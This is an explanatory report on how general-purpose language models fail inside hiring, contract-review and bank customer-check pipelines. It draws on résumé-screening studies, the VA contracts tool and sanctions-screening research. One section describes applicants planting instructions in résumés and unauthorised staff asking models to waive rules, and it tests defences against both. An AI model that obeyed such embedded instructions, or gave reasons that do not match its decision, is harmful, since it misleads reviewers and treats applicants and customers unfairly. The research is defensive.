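# How general-purpose chatbots fail inside consequential decision pipelines

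## How a chatbot becomes part of a decision

A general-purpose model is a language model trained for many tasks, such as the one behind ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot. Most people use these models as chatbots, typing a question and reading the reply. Employers, banks and public bodies also send them a person's file with a fixed question, and use the reply to help decide whether that person gets an interview, an account, a loan or a grant. A decision pipeline is the sequence of steps that turns the file into the outcome.

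The developer neither built nor validated the model for any of these decisions, so the organisation has to supply whatever the decision needs. Grounding means tying the model's output to the case records, defined criteria or known outcomes, so that the output does not depend on what the model learned in training.

### One application from upload to appeal

A programmer applies for a job as a backend software engineer. The employer asks for backend experience and three skills: REST APIs (a common way for programs to exchange data), SQL (a language for querying databases) and automated testing. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) uses this job as an example in its design for screening résumés with language models. The design runs from intake to human review, and notice and appeal come afterward.

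At intake, the programmer uploads a résumé as a PDF. Software extracts the text, may sort it into fields such as education and past jobs, and passes the result to the model, which usually doesn't receive the PDF itself. If the software drops a column that lists past jobs, the model evaluates the programmer without them.

The software then builds a prompt, the text that goes to the model. Someone at the employer or its vendor wrote the fixed part long before this applicant applied. That part should contain both the job requirements and the screening rules, which Roy and colleagues treat as separate. The job requirements list the qualifications, and the screening rules set how an assessment of those qualifications affects the applicant's progress. For example, "No evidence of SQL" is an assessment, and the screening rules determine whether it leads to rejection. The applicant's own text goes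 into the same prompt, also in ordinary language.

The model answers in whatever form the prompt specifies, such as yes or no, a score out of 100, a checklist, or a ranking against other applicants. This form is the decision interface. A cut-off then turns the answer into an action. For example, the employer may invite everyone who scores above 70, which excludes an applicant with 69, or it may invite the top fifty. Ordinary software or office policy applies this cut-off, with no AI involved. A yes-or-no question also has a cut-off, but it is inside the model and nobody at the employer chose it.

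A recruiter reviewing applications that a chatbot has screened may see a score and a short summary before she sees the résumé, and she may never open the files below the cutoff. Reviewers also tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which researchers call automation bias. An employer can therefore honestly describe the model as an aid to its recruiters even when the model's output alone decided the outcome for applicants below the cutoff.

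The programmer gets an email, often a brief rejection that gives no reason. A refused borrower in the United States has a stronger claim, because credit law treats the refusal as an adverse action and requires the lender to notify the person. If the programmer appeals, whoever reconstructs the decision will need the extracted text, the prompt, the model version, the answer and the cut-off as they were when the decision was made. An employer that kept only the score can run the file again but cannot explain the first result. Roy and colleagues add that the record should keep an approved exception separate from the assessment of the evidence, because waiving a requirement does not establish that the applicant meets it.

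### Why a good conversation proves little

Much of the quality control in a chat comes from the person asking. A recruiter who tries a chatbot on a few résumés will probably like the results, because she knows the job, has each résumé in front of her, and types a correction if the reply overlooks something.

A pipeline removes the person who could correct the chatbot's answer. A job applicant, for example, sees neither the question nor the answer, and so can't point out that their SQL experience is on page two of their résumé. The model has to meet a harder standard, decision-grade reliability, which means that its answers are correct, repeatable and explainable in each case, to the level the decision requires. Being helpful on average in conversation is weak evidence that a model meets this standard.

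Roy and colleagues found that a model can lower a résumé's score for missing qualifications and still shortlist it. They prepared 210 artificial résumés for 14 jobs, removing required qualifications from some and adding preferred ones to others, and had four models evaluate each résumé 20 times. For the backend job, MiniMax-M3 gave the complete résumé an average score of 72.0 out of 100 and the version missing three required qualifications an average of 59.5. When the researchers asked it only to shortlist or reject, it shortlisted both versions every time.

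This test covered only one model and one job, and artificial résumés are tidier than real ones. An employer could probably fix this particular fault without changing the model, though, by asking it for a score and testing a cut-off on résumés of known quality. Roy and colleagues accordingly treat readiness as a property of the configured system, which includes the rules, prompts, interface and permissions as well as the model. A vendor's evidence that the model is good is therefore not enough to show that the system is ready.

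Some people in the industry reply that errors are tolerable as long as a person checks the output. Carlton Greene, a partner at the law firm Crowell & Moring, argued this in *Trusting large language models*, a GPT-4-era article in American Banker. He said a model could help draft the suspicious activity report that a bank files when it suspects money laundering, but a human would have to check the facts. This argument is reasonable when the checker has the facts and reads every draft, but it is weaker for screening systems, which organisations buy because nobody has time to read every file. The Spanish bank BBVA was stricter in the same article, saying it will not use a language model where even a single mistake is unacceptable and the model cannot meet the bank's requirements.

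### What 97% accuracy does to 20,000 files

Suppose a model gives the right answer on 97 files in 100. Over 20,000 files it gets 20,000 × 0.03 = 600 wrong.

A short trial will often fail to reveal a 3% error rate. If a buyer tests ten randomly chosen files, the chance that all ten come out right is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, the buyer would have to check 99 files against answers known to be correct.

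Pipelines also chain steps together. Software extracts the text, a model matches it to the right person's records, another call to the model assesses it, and a further call writes the summary for the reviewer. If each of the four steps is 97% accurate, the errors are independent and any one of them spoils the file, then the share of sound files is 0.97⁴, about 88.5%. The number that go wrong is

20,000 × (1 − 0.97⁴) ≈ 2,290.

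The assumption that errors are independent is the weakest of these. The total could be as low as 600, if the same difficult files cause errors at every step, or as high as 2,400, if no file causes errors at more than one. A later step that catches earlier mistakes would lower the total. Without such a step, and with independent errors, each step would need to be about 99.24% accurate to keep the total at 600.

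An organisation also can't tell from the accuracy figure which files are wrong. Financial firms must run KYC ("know your customer") checks to establish who each customer is and what risk of financial crime the customer poses. If 400 of a bank's 20,000 customers are real risks, a system that clears everybody is 98% accurate, which is higher than the model above, but it misses all 400.

Human screeners also make mistakes, and Roy and colleagues cite field studies that found hiring discrimination in the United States and India. The model should be compared with the process it replaces, and at 97% accuracy it may well do better. But a dozen clerks misjudge different files for different reasons, so an applicant who fails with one might pass with another. A single model given the same prompt each time can misjudge every file that shares some feature, such as an unfamiliar foreign degree. The 600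 errors may then fall largely on the same kind of applicant, and a second run is likely to repeat them.

### No records, no criterion, no outcomes

Whether a better model would help depends a good deal on what sort of grounding the pipeline lacks.

A chatbot sometimes lacks the records it needs. When a bank employee types in a customer's name and asks whether the person has links to crime, the model answers from its training data, which may cover only someone else with that name, or nobody. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software first fetches relevant documents and the model answers from those. Banks interviewed in the GPT-4 period often cited it as their protection against hallucination, the invention of false facts. Seth Dobrin, a former global chief AI officer at IBM, objected in American Banker that retrieval only limits the response to a particular set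 of data, and that the underlying model is the same and can still invent facts. In response to a related complaint, Javier Rodriguez Soler of BBVA pointed out that newer and larger models tended to hallucinate less. Both can be right. Better models misreport their documents less often, but they still can't report a court record that the pipeline never fetched.

In other pipelines, the records are complete but the criterion is missing. The prompt uses a term such as "strong candidate" or "relevant" project, but nobody has written down what would count. US officials relied on a question of this sort when they used ChatGPT to pick out humanities grants for cancellation. The model still answers fluently because it supplies a meaning drawn from its training. A more capable model may infer the organisation's intention more plausibly, but it cannot apply a rule that does not exist, and an auditor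 would have nothing to check the answers against.

The third gap concerns whether the people the pipeline selects turn out as predicted. Older scoring software is trained on this information. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) describes how classical machine learning adjusts a model's internal parameters until it reliably reproduces the known results of past cases. For a lender, the cases are old applications and the results are repayment or default. A general-purpose model asked for a default risk has had no such training on the lender's loans. It may write "12%", but nobody knows the calibration of such figures (how closely they match how often borrowers default) until someone compares them with actual defaults.

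The organisation can test the model without waiting for the next release by running it on old files whose outcomes it knows and comparing its scores with those outcomes. The outcome data is imperfect, since a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, and an employer's past hires reflect its past preferences. Even so, the test can show when a score has no predictive value.

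### How common these uses are

General-purpose models spread quickly in part because an organisation can use them without the slow work of assembling past cases. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance suggests that firms took up generative AI, which includes chatbots, rapidly partly because packaged products need little or no in-house engineering. In its survey, 71% of financial firms were at least piloting generative AI, close to the 75% for classical machine learning. The survey also found that 63% had internal workflows that run on outside companies' foundation models, the large models that vendors adapt to many tasks.

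It is much harder to establish how many of those workflows decide anything about a customer. The same survey found that 54% of firms were piloting or using AI in credit risk and underwriting, and 52% in anti-money-laundering and know-your-customer work. Those figures combine chatbots with purpose-built scoring software, and pilots with live systems, so the share of surveyed firms that use a general-purpose model in credit work could be anywhere up to 54%.

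The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority received responses from 196 firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 86% of those firms used AI, and generative AI made up 56% of the systems they reported. In the Bank of England's 2024 report of the same name, foundation models made up 17% of use cases. The two categories are not identical and the respondents changed, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain, but generative AI's share almost certainly rose.

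The 2026 survey also covered AI agents, systems that carry out a task through a series of actions. Among the 105 firms that answered the detailed questions, 80% used agents to support decisions, and at most 9% let agents approve customer outcomes or planned to within the coming year. Firms may still delegate decisions informally, because when an agent recommends a refusal and a hurried employee accepts it, the agent's role still counts as decision support. Of these firms, 94% had a firm-wide AI policy, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring of their systems.

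Broader adoption figures are less informative. Central Banking's *Over 90% of Japan's financial institutions use GenAI* (2026) reports a Bank of Japan survey that counted use for any purpose, which can include drafting emails. Results also depend on which firms are surveyed, because larger firms adopt AI more often. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites an official survey from early 2025 in which 21% of finance and real-estate firms had adopted AI, alongside the regulators' 2024 figure of about 75%.

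General-purpose chatbots are even harder to separate from other AI tools in figures on hiring. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) states that 90% of US employers use AI screening tools to sort and rank applicants. The Stanford researchers studied one vendor's purpose-built software across 4 million applications to 150 employers. Its machine-learning models labelled each applicant "recommend" or "do not recommend". The software produced racial disparities, so building a tool specifically for hiring does not guarantee fairness.

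The other recent hiring numbers come from companies in the résumé business, which benefit when applicants worry about automated screening. Resume Genius (2026) found that the share of hiring managers reporting AI in résumé screening rose from 35% to 58% in a year. MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* (2026) put AI use in hiring decisions at 73%, based on a March 2026 survey of 1,000 US human-resources employees. WICPA's summary of that survey, *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026), reports that 65% of hiring managers said AI rejects applicants before any human looks at them. Some of those managers may have meant a language model, and others a simpler filter, such as one that rejects applicants without a work permit.

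## What the model is given to read

Before a model can assess a contract or a résumé, a program has to extract the text from the file, shorten it if it exceeds a limit, and add it to the instructions. The model usually can't check this text against the original, so it treats it as the record.

### From file to prompt

Extracting text from a PDF is hard because the file mainly records where each character goes on the page and often doesn't record which words belong together. If a résumé has job titles in one column and skills in another, software that reads straight across the page will mix the two. A contract may have a table listing a price ceiling, the amount spent so far and the cost of an optional extra year. If the software loses the column headings, the model gets three unlabelled dollar figures. A scanned page contains only a picture, so the software has to recognise the characters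 and may misread a digit. If character recognition is switched off, the model gets no text from that page.

Many current models can read an image of a page directly, which avoids some of these errors, but a pipeline that sends only extracted text gets no benefit.

The software may then cut the text, because every model has a limit on how much it can process at once. Vendors also usually charge by the amount of text, so developers have a reason to cut even when the whole file would fit. The simplest method keeps the beginning and drops the rest. For a contract, that can keep the cover sheet and lose the description of the work. Unless the prompt mentions the cut, the model may have no way to detect that text is missing.

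Finally, the software inserts the text into a template that holds the instructions. Mistakes here include leaving one applicant's text in the next applicant's prompt or attaching instructions meant for a different step.

### The Veterans Affairs contracts tool

In February 2025 President Trump ordered US agencies to review their contracts and grants within 30 days. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals, had about 76,000 contracts by its own count. On March 17 Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in health care or government, started work there for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting group then run by Elon Musk. On his second day he finished the first version of an AI tool for reviewing the contracts, using AI to help write the code. The non-profit newsroom ProPublica (2025) obtained the code and a list of the contracts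 the tool had flagged, and showed them to half a dozen experts in AI and procurement. All of them said the tool was flawed.

In his online diary, Lavingia describes a plan to extract the text from the contract PDFs, have a language model flag contracts for possible cancellation, and collect the flagged ones in a spreadsheet for review. The tool called the model twice for each contract, once to pull out details such as the contract number and total value, and once to judge whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that the VA could cancel.

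Both calls gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of the document. ProPublica puts that at about 2,500 words, though in ordinary English it is closer to 1,700. A 60-page contract with 3,000 characters per page has 180,000 characters, so the model would have received less than 6% of it.

Cutting the contract text hid reasons to cancel as well as reasons to keep. Lavingia prompted the model to flag diversity programmes, for example, but it flagged very few contracts for that reason. Procurement experts pointed out that the first few pages of a contract are very unlikely to mention them.

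The errors in contract values were much larger. The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. In some cases the tool had supplied an outdated version of the contract with a misleadingly large amount, and in others the model had taken an irrelevant number from the page. Public databases such as USASpending already held the correct values. Waldo Jaquith, a former Obama appointee who has also overseen IT contracting at the Treasury Department, said the tool's makers had looked for information "where it's easy to get, rather than where it's correct". Anyone who sorted the spreadsheet by value would have seen the same figure more than a thousand times, which should have been a warning.

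One of the flagged contracts covered the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to move patients. The model had returned "not found" for every field but flagged the contract anyway, assuming the work was administrative. The contract describes the lifts as critical safety devices. The extraction or the cut may have removed that passage, or the model may have overlooked it. With every field empty, the tool should have abstained, which means passing the case on undecided because the evidence is insufficient.

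The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. ProPublica confirmed that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen of them, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research and another to analyse blood samples for a VA research project.

Lavingia acknowledged the errors and said VA staff later corrected them. He added that nobody cancelled a contract without human review, and told ProPublica, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." The VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, told ProPublica that decisions followed several levels of review, including review by the career experts responsible for each contract.

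Some of the evidence supports this reply. The leaked files included results from the first attempts to run the code, according to *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool 'Munching' Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* (2025), from the investigative journalism network GIJN, so they may show errors that staff later fixed. Many of the VA's cancellations also didn't involve the tool. A VA press release (2025) announced 585 of them on March 5, almost two weeks before Lavingia wrote the tool.

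However, correcting a dollar value does not correct a flag based on a contract's first few pages. A reviewer would have had to open the full contract to find what the model had missed, and the VA's reviewers were often short of time. Heckman (2026), in *VA’s contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews*, reports on an inspector general's review of the wider cancellation effort. The review also found that the VA generally complied with the requirements for terminating contracts.

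In that review, the inspector general counted 435 terminated contracts, worth about $1.1 billion, among 2,210 examined, according to *VA Urged by DOGE to Cut 435 Programs Last Year* (Mordowanec, 2026). The count includes terminations for any reason, so it doesn't show how many began with a flag from Lavingia's tool.

Oliverio (2026), in *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds*, notes that the VA had initially reported a total of $120.9 billion. A blog post about the review, Bureaucracy Times' *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million* (2026), attributes the inflated values to a tracking dashboard that miscalculated them and to officials who didn't know contracting terms, rather than to the language model. Ordinary software can corrupt a record just as badly as a language model can, and in this case the wrong figures reached Congress.

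### Which faults a newer model would remove

A current model could read most contracts whole. In 2025, OpenAI offered models that accepted more than 50 times as much text as the tool supplied, but Lavingia said he had to use an older one that the VA already had under contract. A current model would also be better at picking out the total when a contract lists several amounts, and would probably be more likely to flag that a record full of "not found" gives no basis for a decision.

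A newer model would have received the same opening pages, though, because the 10,000-character limit was in Lavingia's code. Given an outdated contract, it would have accurately reported the outdated value. The remedy for the wrong values was to look them up in the public database instead of asking a language model.

Another fault was that the tool placed the same general instructions before both calls, so the model received guidance about which services to cancel when it only needed to copy out details such as the contract number. Experts told ProPublica that irrelevant instructions can confuse a model. A newer model might handle them better, but the prompt would still lack an adequate definition of what the VA meant by "direct patient care".

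ProPublica found that every clarification the tool's makers had added to the prompt in response to a past error dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag, never with contracts it had flagged wrongly. Lavingia thought one passage probably dated from a session in which a DOGE colleague complained that the tool wasn't aggressive enough.

Simple checks in ordinary software would have caught much of this before anyone used the list. For example, the code could have recorded what fraction of each document the model received and sent every contract with empty fields to a person.

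### How evidence can act as an instruction

After Lavingia published his code, VA contractors wrote to ask him how they could keep their contracts or why they had lost them. Anyone whose documents go into a pipeline has an interest in how it processes them. A contractor who learned that the model was given only the opening pages could make sure those pages mentioned patient care.

An embedded instruction is text inside a submitted document that is addressed to the model and meant to steer its answer. Roy and colleagues cite 2025 press coverage of job applicants who put such text in their résumés.

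The technique can work because a language model receives its instructions and its evidence in the same form. A well-built payroll program keeps commands separate from data, so it stores whatever someone types into the surname field without executing it. A language model processes the employer's rules and the applicant's résumé as one sequence of text. Markers show where each part begins and ends, and developers train models to prioritize the employer's part, but this training only makes the model less likely to follow instructions in the résumé. The model also can't ignore the résumé, because it has to assess it.

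Text extraction can make the problem worse. It often discards colour and font size, so words that a recruiter cannot see on the page may reach the model as ordinary text.

Instructions can also come from inside the organisation, and whether the model should follow them depends on the sender's authority as well as the content. An HR administrator may have the authority to waive a job requirement for one candidate, while an ordinary recruiter who types the same request does not. Most research on these attacks assumes an outsider is attacking a system that its developer defends, and Roy and colleagues argue that this overlooks differences in authority among an organisation's own staff. A system that refused every request to change a rule would be secure, but it would also block the administrator.

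### Marking sources and permissions

In their second study, Roy and colleagues tested whether models could respect these distinctions. They used four models whose weights anyone can download: MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B. For the insider requests, they prepared 56 artificial résumés, four for each of 14 jobs, and half lacked three required qualifications. A user without the necessary authority then asked the model to drop a mandatory requirement and shortlist the candidate.

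When the prompt contained the hiring rule but didn't state who could change it, the models complied about 65% of the time. The researchers then tested two statements of permissions. One barred every user from changing the rule. The other let only certain users change it, and the employer's software indicated which kind of user was making the request. Each statement cut compliance to about 6%.

Compliance fell to about 1% when the researchers also replaced the spaces between the user's words with a special character, which visibly marked the whole request as the user's. Most of the improvement had already come from stating the permissions, which takes an employer very little effort.

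The version with individual permissions is more useful than the ban because it allows legitimate exceptions. When it was combined with marking, three of the four models granted every authorised request. GPT-OSS-120B refused every unauthorised one, including requests from users who falsely claimed to be administrators. The software supplied the user's real status separately from the request, so the model did not have to judge whether these claims were true.

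For the attacks by applicants, the researchers placed instructions at the top, middle or end of a résumé. These were demands for a favourable result, claims that the employer had approved an exception, or attempts to loosen the standard of evidence. The defences included a warning that the résumé was evidence and had no authority to change the rules. The researchers tried this warning alone and combined with boundary lines around the résumé, the same marking of spaces, or an encoding that the model had to decode.

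Roy and colleagues summarise the effect as a fall in compliance from about 96% to below 6%. The models differed greatly, so that summary is not a reliable guide for an employer. Without protection, three of the four frequently obeyed the embedded instructions. The warning alone stopped every attempt on GPT-OSS-120B. MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro complied much less often once the prompt combined the warning with marking. Nemotron-3-Ultra continued to comply even then.

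An employer using Nemotron-3-Ultra would therefore gain from changing the model, whereas the problem with insider requests was mostly missing information in the prompt. Neither changing the model nor adding that information guarantees correct results. Roy and colleagues note that a prompt can tell the model about permissions, but the surrounding software has to enforce them. For example, the software could refuse to record a waiver unless the person logged in has the right to grant one, whatever answer the model returns.

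The study also used a fixed set of attacks, so an applicant who could try different versions and learn from the results might succeed more often. The researchers have not yet tested whether the defences make models worse at reading genuine qualifications, which is a reasonable worry when every space in a résumé is replaced with a symbol.

### Reasons that change with the decision

Employers often ask the model to explain its answer, and a reviewer might expect a manipulated decision to come with a suspicious explanation. Roy and colleagues checked this by comparing the model's answers on the same case with and without an attempt to manipulate the model, in 2,191 comparisons where the decision without manipulation went against what the attacker wanted.

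The decision flipped in the attacker's favour in 93 of these, and in all 93 the justification had a new problem. This was almost inevitable because the qualifications and the hiring rule had not changed, so an accurate justification could support the opposite decision only if the original decision was wrong.

Whether a reviewer could see the problem matters more. In one example, the model changed its decision from reject to shortlist, changed its finding on the requirements from unmet to met, and gave a matching explanation. Someone who read only the assessment would find nothing odd. In another, the model switched to rejecting a candidate, but its explanation still supported shortlisting them. Software that compares the decision with the stated reasons could catch that contradiction, but it would not flag the first example.

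The decision stayed the same in the other 2,098 comparisons, but 8 of those (0.4%) had a new problem in the justification. Five came from MiniMax-M3 and three from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An employer that looked only for changed decisions would miss these cases, and a false finding about a qualification could stay in the applicant's record.

Someone has to compare such a finding with the résumé to catch it. If the prompt requires the model to quote the passage behind each finding, software can help by searching the extracted text for the quotation. A person still has to judge whether the passage proves the qualification, and should check the original file in case the extraction lost something.

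## Invented facts and mistaken identity in customer checks

A model reviewing a contract or a résumé may misread it, but it has a text to work from. In a customer check, an employee may type in only a name.

Banks run know-your-customer (KYC) checks when a customer opens an account and repeat them later. The bank uses identity documents to confirm who the customer is, checks the customer against sanctions lists, searches the news for links to crime (the adverse media check), and combines the findings into a risk rating. Each step relies on the one before, so if the bank starts with the wrong birth date, it can later attribute a stranger's criminal record to the customer.

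### Identity documents

A model that accepts images can copy the name, birth date and document number from a photograph of a passport. It can also comment on whether the layout looks right, because its training probably included pictures and descriptions of passports. But only the issuing authority's records can confirm whether a government issued that particular passport or whether the owner has reported it stolen. A pipeline without access to those records can check only the passport's appearance.

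Copying errors are easier to catch. The two lines of coded text at the bottom of a passport's photo page include check digits, which ordinary software can recalculate from the document number, birth date and expiry date. A single misread digit in the birth date changes the result, so the software can reject the copy. This matters because the birth date is often all that distinguishes the customer from a namesake on a sanctions list.

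### Sanctions lists and namesakes

A sanctions list names people and organisations that banks may not serve. If an employee asks a chatbot whether a new customer is on one, the model may give the history of a listed businessman with the same name as the customer's. If a government added the customer last week, the model may answer that no sanctions apply, because its training data predates the change.

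A trial with famous names would hide both problems. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), three language models recognised nearly all the public figures in the test and recalled their gender and age with more than 97% accuracy, but few bank customers are public figures. The study is about memory shortcuts, in which a model fills a gap in a text with information from its training about the person named there. If a customer shares a politician's name, a model given the customer's file could still fill gaps in it with facts about the politician.

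With both records in the prompt, the model only has to judge whether they describe the same person or company. Older screening software does this by fuzzy matching, which scores how similar two pieces of text are. Allen and Hatfield (2025), in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, compared the two approaches at the Federal Reserve Board. They paired each of 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from US sanctions lists with an identical copy, a variant, a similar but different one, and an unrelated one. For example, "Havin Bank Ltd" is a variant of "Havin Bank Limited", but "Haven Banking Co." is a different bank.

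Models from four families scored each pair from 0 to 100. On average, across cut-offs from 80 to 95, the larger models produced 92% fewer false matches than the best fuzzy method and found 11% more true matches. Allen and Hatfield suggest that knowledge from training helped, since the models appear to know the street layouts of many major cities and the usual abbreviations for types of company. Such knowledge can therefore help a model interpret a record, as long as the pipeline supplies the record.

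The study did not test the names of individuals or screen anyone against a complete list. All ten countries it covered use the Roman alphabet, but many names on the US lists come from Russian, Arabic, Chinese or Farsi. The larger models were also slow, taking about three minutes for 400 comparisons that fuzzy matching finished in seven milliseconds. When software settled the clear cases and sent only the uncertain ones to a model, the time fell by 45% with no loss of accuracy.

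In *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, Huyut (2026) used fuzzy matching to compare the personal names of 12,200 invented customers with 7,103 entries from the UK and EU sanctions lists, then had three open models decide which of the resulting alerts to clear. A written policy allowed them to clear an alert only if the birth dates truly conflicted or the names were clearly different. Some of the customers were listed people with a variant spelling or a small slip in the birth date, such as a swapped day and month. Others were namesakes born at least five years from any listed date.

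Per 1,000 customers, the models sent between 0.6 and 16.9 innocent people to an investigator, compared with 24.4 for a simple rule based on birth dates. But the models wrongly cleared about 2% of the listed people who had triggered an alert. Without 21 listed people whose birth dates in the test data conflicted with the list, the rule missed nobody and the models missed between 1.6% and 2.2%. Huyut found that the test software had created those conflicts, which had made the rule seem to do as badly as the models.

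The three models failed for different reasons. One treated small errors in dates as conflicts, which the policy prohibited. Another treated typing variants of the same name as different names. The third cleared some alerts even though its own explanation supported escalating them. A newer model might make fewer of these mistakes, but ordinary code can already compare dates without error. Huyut therefore recommends a fixed date check before the model runs, and escalation whenever a name is in doubt.

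The screening missed the most listed people before any model was involved. Fuzzy matching found only 69% of listed people whose Arabic names had a Turkish spelling, such as Abdurrahman for Abd al-Rahman. A second search method raised that to 74%. The rest never triggered an alert, so no model or analyst would have reviewed them.

Background text can help identify people when names and dates are not enough. *How LLMs are changing screening* describes experiments by OpenSanctions, a company that combines sanctions lists and registers of politicians into one database. One model judges whether two records describe the same person, a second looks for reasons to distrust that judgment, and a person decides when the models disagree. Two Austrian records had a similarity score of 0.97, but the system correctly kept them apart because one described a deputy council member in Schlins and the other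 a deputy in a different village, Schruns. The models have, however, had trouble matching records of a defence minister who later became prime minister.

### Why most hits are wrong

Even an accurate check produces mostly false hits when very few customers have a relevant record. Suppose that 50 of a bank's 100,000 customers have one, and that the check flags 95% of them (its sensitivity) and passes 99% of the other customers (its specificity). It would correctly flag about 48 customers and wrongly flag about 1,000.

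True hits: 50 × 0.95 = 47.5

False hits: 99,950 × 0.01 = 999.5

Share of hits that are right: 47.5 / (47.5 + 999.5) ≈ 4.5%

More than 19 out of 20 flagged customers have no record. Raising sensitivity to 100% would increase the share of correct flags to only 4.8%, while raising specificity to 99.9% would increase it to 32%.

Benchmark scores can hide this problem, because benchmarks often contain far more true matches than a bank would see. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) contains 755,540 pairs of records from sanctions lists and other registers. GPT-4o scored 99.0% and an older rule-based matcher scored 91.3% on F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of reported matches that are right. However, 77% of the pairs were true matches, so a program that answered "match" every time would have scored 87%.

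Despite its high score, the rule-based matcher wrongly matched about 61% of the pairs that described different people or things, as calculated from its published results. In one pair, two men on Pakistan's list of banned persons had the same name but different fathers and national identity numbers. The matcher scored them at 0.98, close to the maximum.

### What each error costs

A false clearance lets a sanctioned person or a criminal use the bank. This can break the law and lead to a fine, and may go unnoticed for years. A false alarm takes up an analyst's time and delays the customer.

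Suppose a review costs $50 and missing someone with a record costs $500,000 on average. A review is worthwhile whenever the chance of a record is above 50/500,000, or 1 in 10,000. A flagged customer in the example has about a 1 in 22 chance, so the bank should review every hit even though most are wrong. It should not refuse every flagged customer, because that would turn away about 1,000 people with no record to stop 47 who have one.

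These costs also affect whether a model should clear hits before anyone reviews them. Suppose it removes 92% of the false hits, as Allen and Hatfield found, and wrongly clears 2% of the true ones, roughly as Huyut's models did. The bank saves about 920 reviews and misses about one more person with a record. This is a good trade only if missing that person costs less than about $48,000, the price of roughly 970 reviews at $50 each. The two percentages come from different tests, so a bank would need to measure both on its own alerts, along with how many true hits its analysts miss when they work through a thousand alerts.

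A single accuracy score is a poor guide to this choice. When Smith and colleagues used software to improve the prompt for a small open model, its F1 score rose from 97.8% to 98.2%, but the share of true matches it missed, which a bank would wrongly clear, tripled from 0.7% to 2.1%.

### Searching the news

No official list covers everyone with links to crime, so an adverse media check has to look for them in the news. A model answering from memory may invent an arrest, attribute a namesake's conviction to the customer, or miss a trial that began last month. Retrieval should help most with recent news, because a search can find articles published after the model was trained.

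Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank (2026) built such a system at the University of Luxembourg, described in *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* ("AML" stands for anti-money-laundering). The software retrieves the top ten Google results for a name and splits the pages into short passages. For each page, the model receives the most relevant passages and scores three things from 0 to 1: whether the page describes a person with that name, how negative the description is, and how risky the person's activity is. It explains each score in writing. A final call to the model produces an overall risk score.

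The researchers tested the system on four groups of people with each of Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1-Mini. The low-risk group, computer scientists with many publications, had average scores between 0.015 and 0.029. Average scores were between 0.06 and 0.09 for politicians and other holders of prominent public office, about 0.17 for people on financial regulators' warning and penalty lists, and between 0.73 and 0.86 for people under US sanctions.

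The order is what a bank would want, but the average score for people on the regulators' lists is only 0.18. Since no score can be negative, at most 36% of them can have scored 0.5 or above, so a bank with a cut-off of 0.5 would have passed at least 64%. Some of these people may have received only minor warnings, and the bank could choose a lower cut-off. But Chernakov and colleagues report neither the size of the groups nor the error rate at any cut-off, so a bank can't work out how many more false alarms a lower cut-off would cause.

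The test was also easier than real screening. Prolific researchers tend to fill the first page of search results for their own names, and a search for a sanctioned person will often bring up the sanctions. A plumber who shares a name with a fraudster would be a harder case. The system's first question wouldn't rule out an article about the fraudster, because the question is only whether the page describes a person with the customer's name. Adding a birth date or employer to the question would help when the article mentions one.

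Chernakov and colleagues did not run the same models without retrieval, so their results don't show how much the retrieved pages improved accuracy. They acknowledge that the system misses anything Google doesn't rank highly, covers only sources in English and gives old news the same weight as new. They also say the model may still invent a justification, and they recommend human review for high-stakes decisions.

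Retrieval also lets the subject of the check influence the evidence. OpenSanctions notes that public relations firms have edited the Wikipedia pages of politicians and billionaires, and expects that somebody will eventually plant an instruction for chatbots in an official biography. It therefore relies mainly on government and parliamentary sources and links each fact to its source. The links let an auditor see later what a decision was based on, though they don't prevent manipulation.

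### From findings to a risk rating

The rating determines how closely the bank monitors the account, and sometimes whether it opens one. A model with no records has to base the rating on general information from its training data about the customer's country and trade, which may be out of date. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, normally revises its lists of high-risk countries three times a year. A pipeline can give the model the current lists along with the results of the earlier steps.

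Supplied records can also mislead the model. If the adverse media check has confused the customer with a namesake, the prompt for the rating may present the namesake's fraud conviction as an established finding about the customer. The bank's own notes may contain opinions as well as facts. OpenSanctions gives the example of the private bank Coutts, whose internal documents about the politician Nigel Farage became public in 2023 and mixed insulting remarks about him with financial details. The bank would still have to decide which of these notes belong in the prompt, even with a newer model that read them more fluently.

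Outsiders have little way of knowing how often language models make these mistakes at banks. Huyut points out that the published studies of language models in live KYC systems all use proprietary data, so other researchers can't examine the cases that went wrong. In many countries, laws against tipping off suspects also restrict what a bank can tell a customer it has reported. A customer mistaken for a criminal by a model may never learn why the bank closed their account.

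### The football match that never took place

The best-documented case of an invented fact in an official risk assessment comes from West Midlands Police, which had to explain itself to inspectors and to Parliament. On November 6, 2025, the Birmingham football club Aston Villa played the Israeli team Maccabi Tel Aviv without visiting fans. The police had recommended excluding them, and the city council's safety advisory group, in which local officials and the emergency services advise on public events, had decided to do so. The police had to assess what Maccabi fans had done elsewhere, especially in Amsterdam in November 2024, when the team played Ajax. A bank asks much the same question about a customer in an adverse media check.

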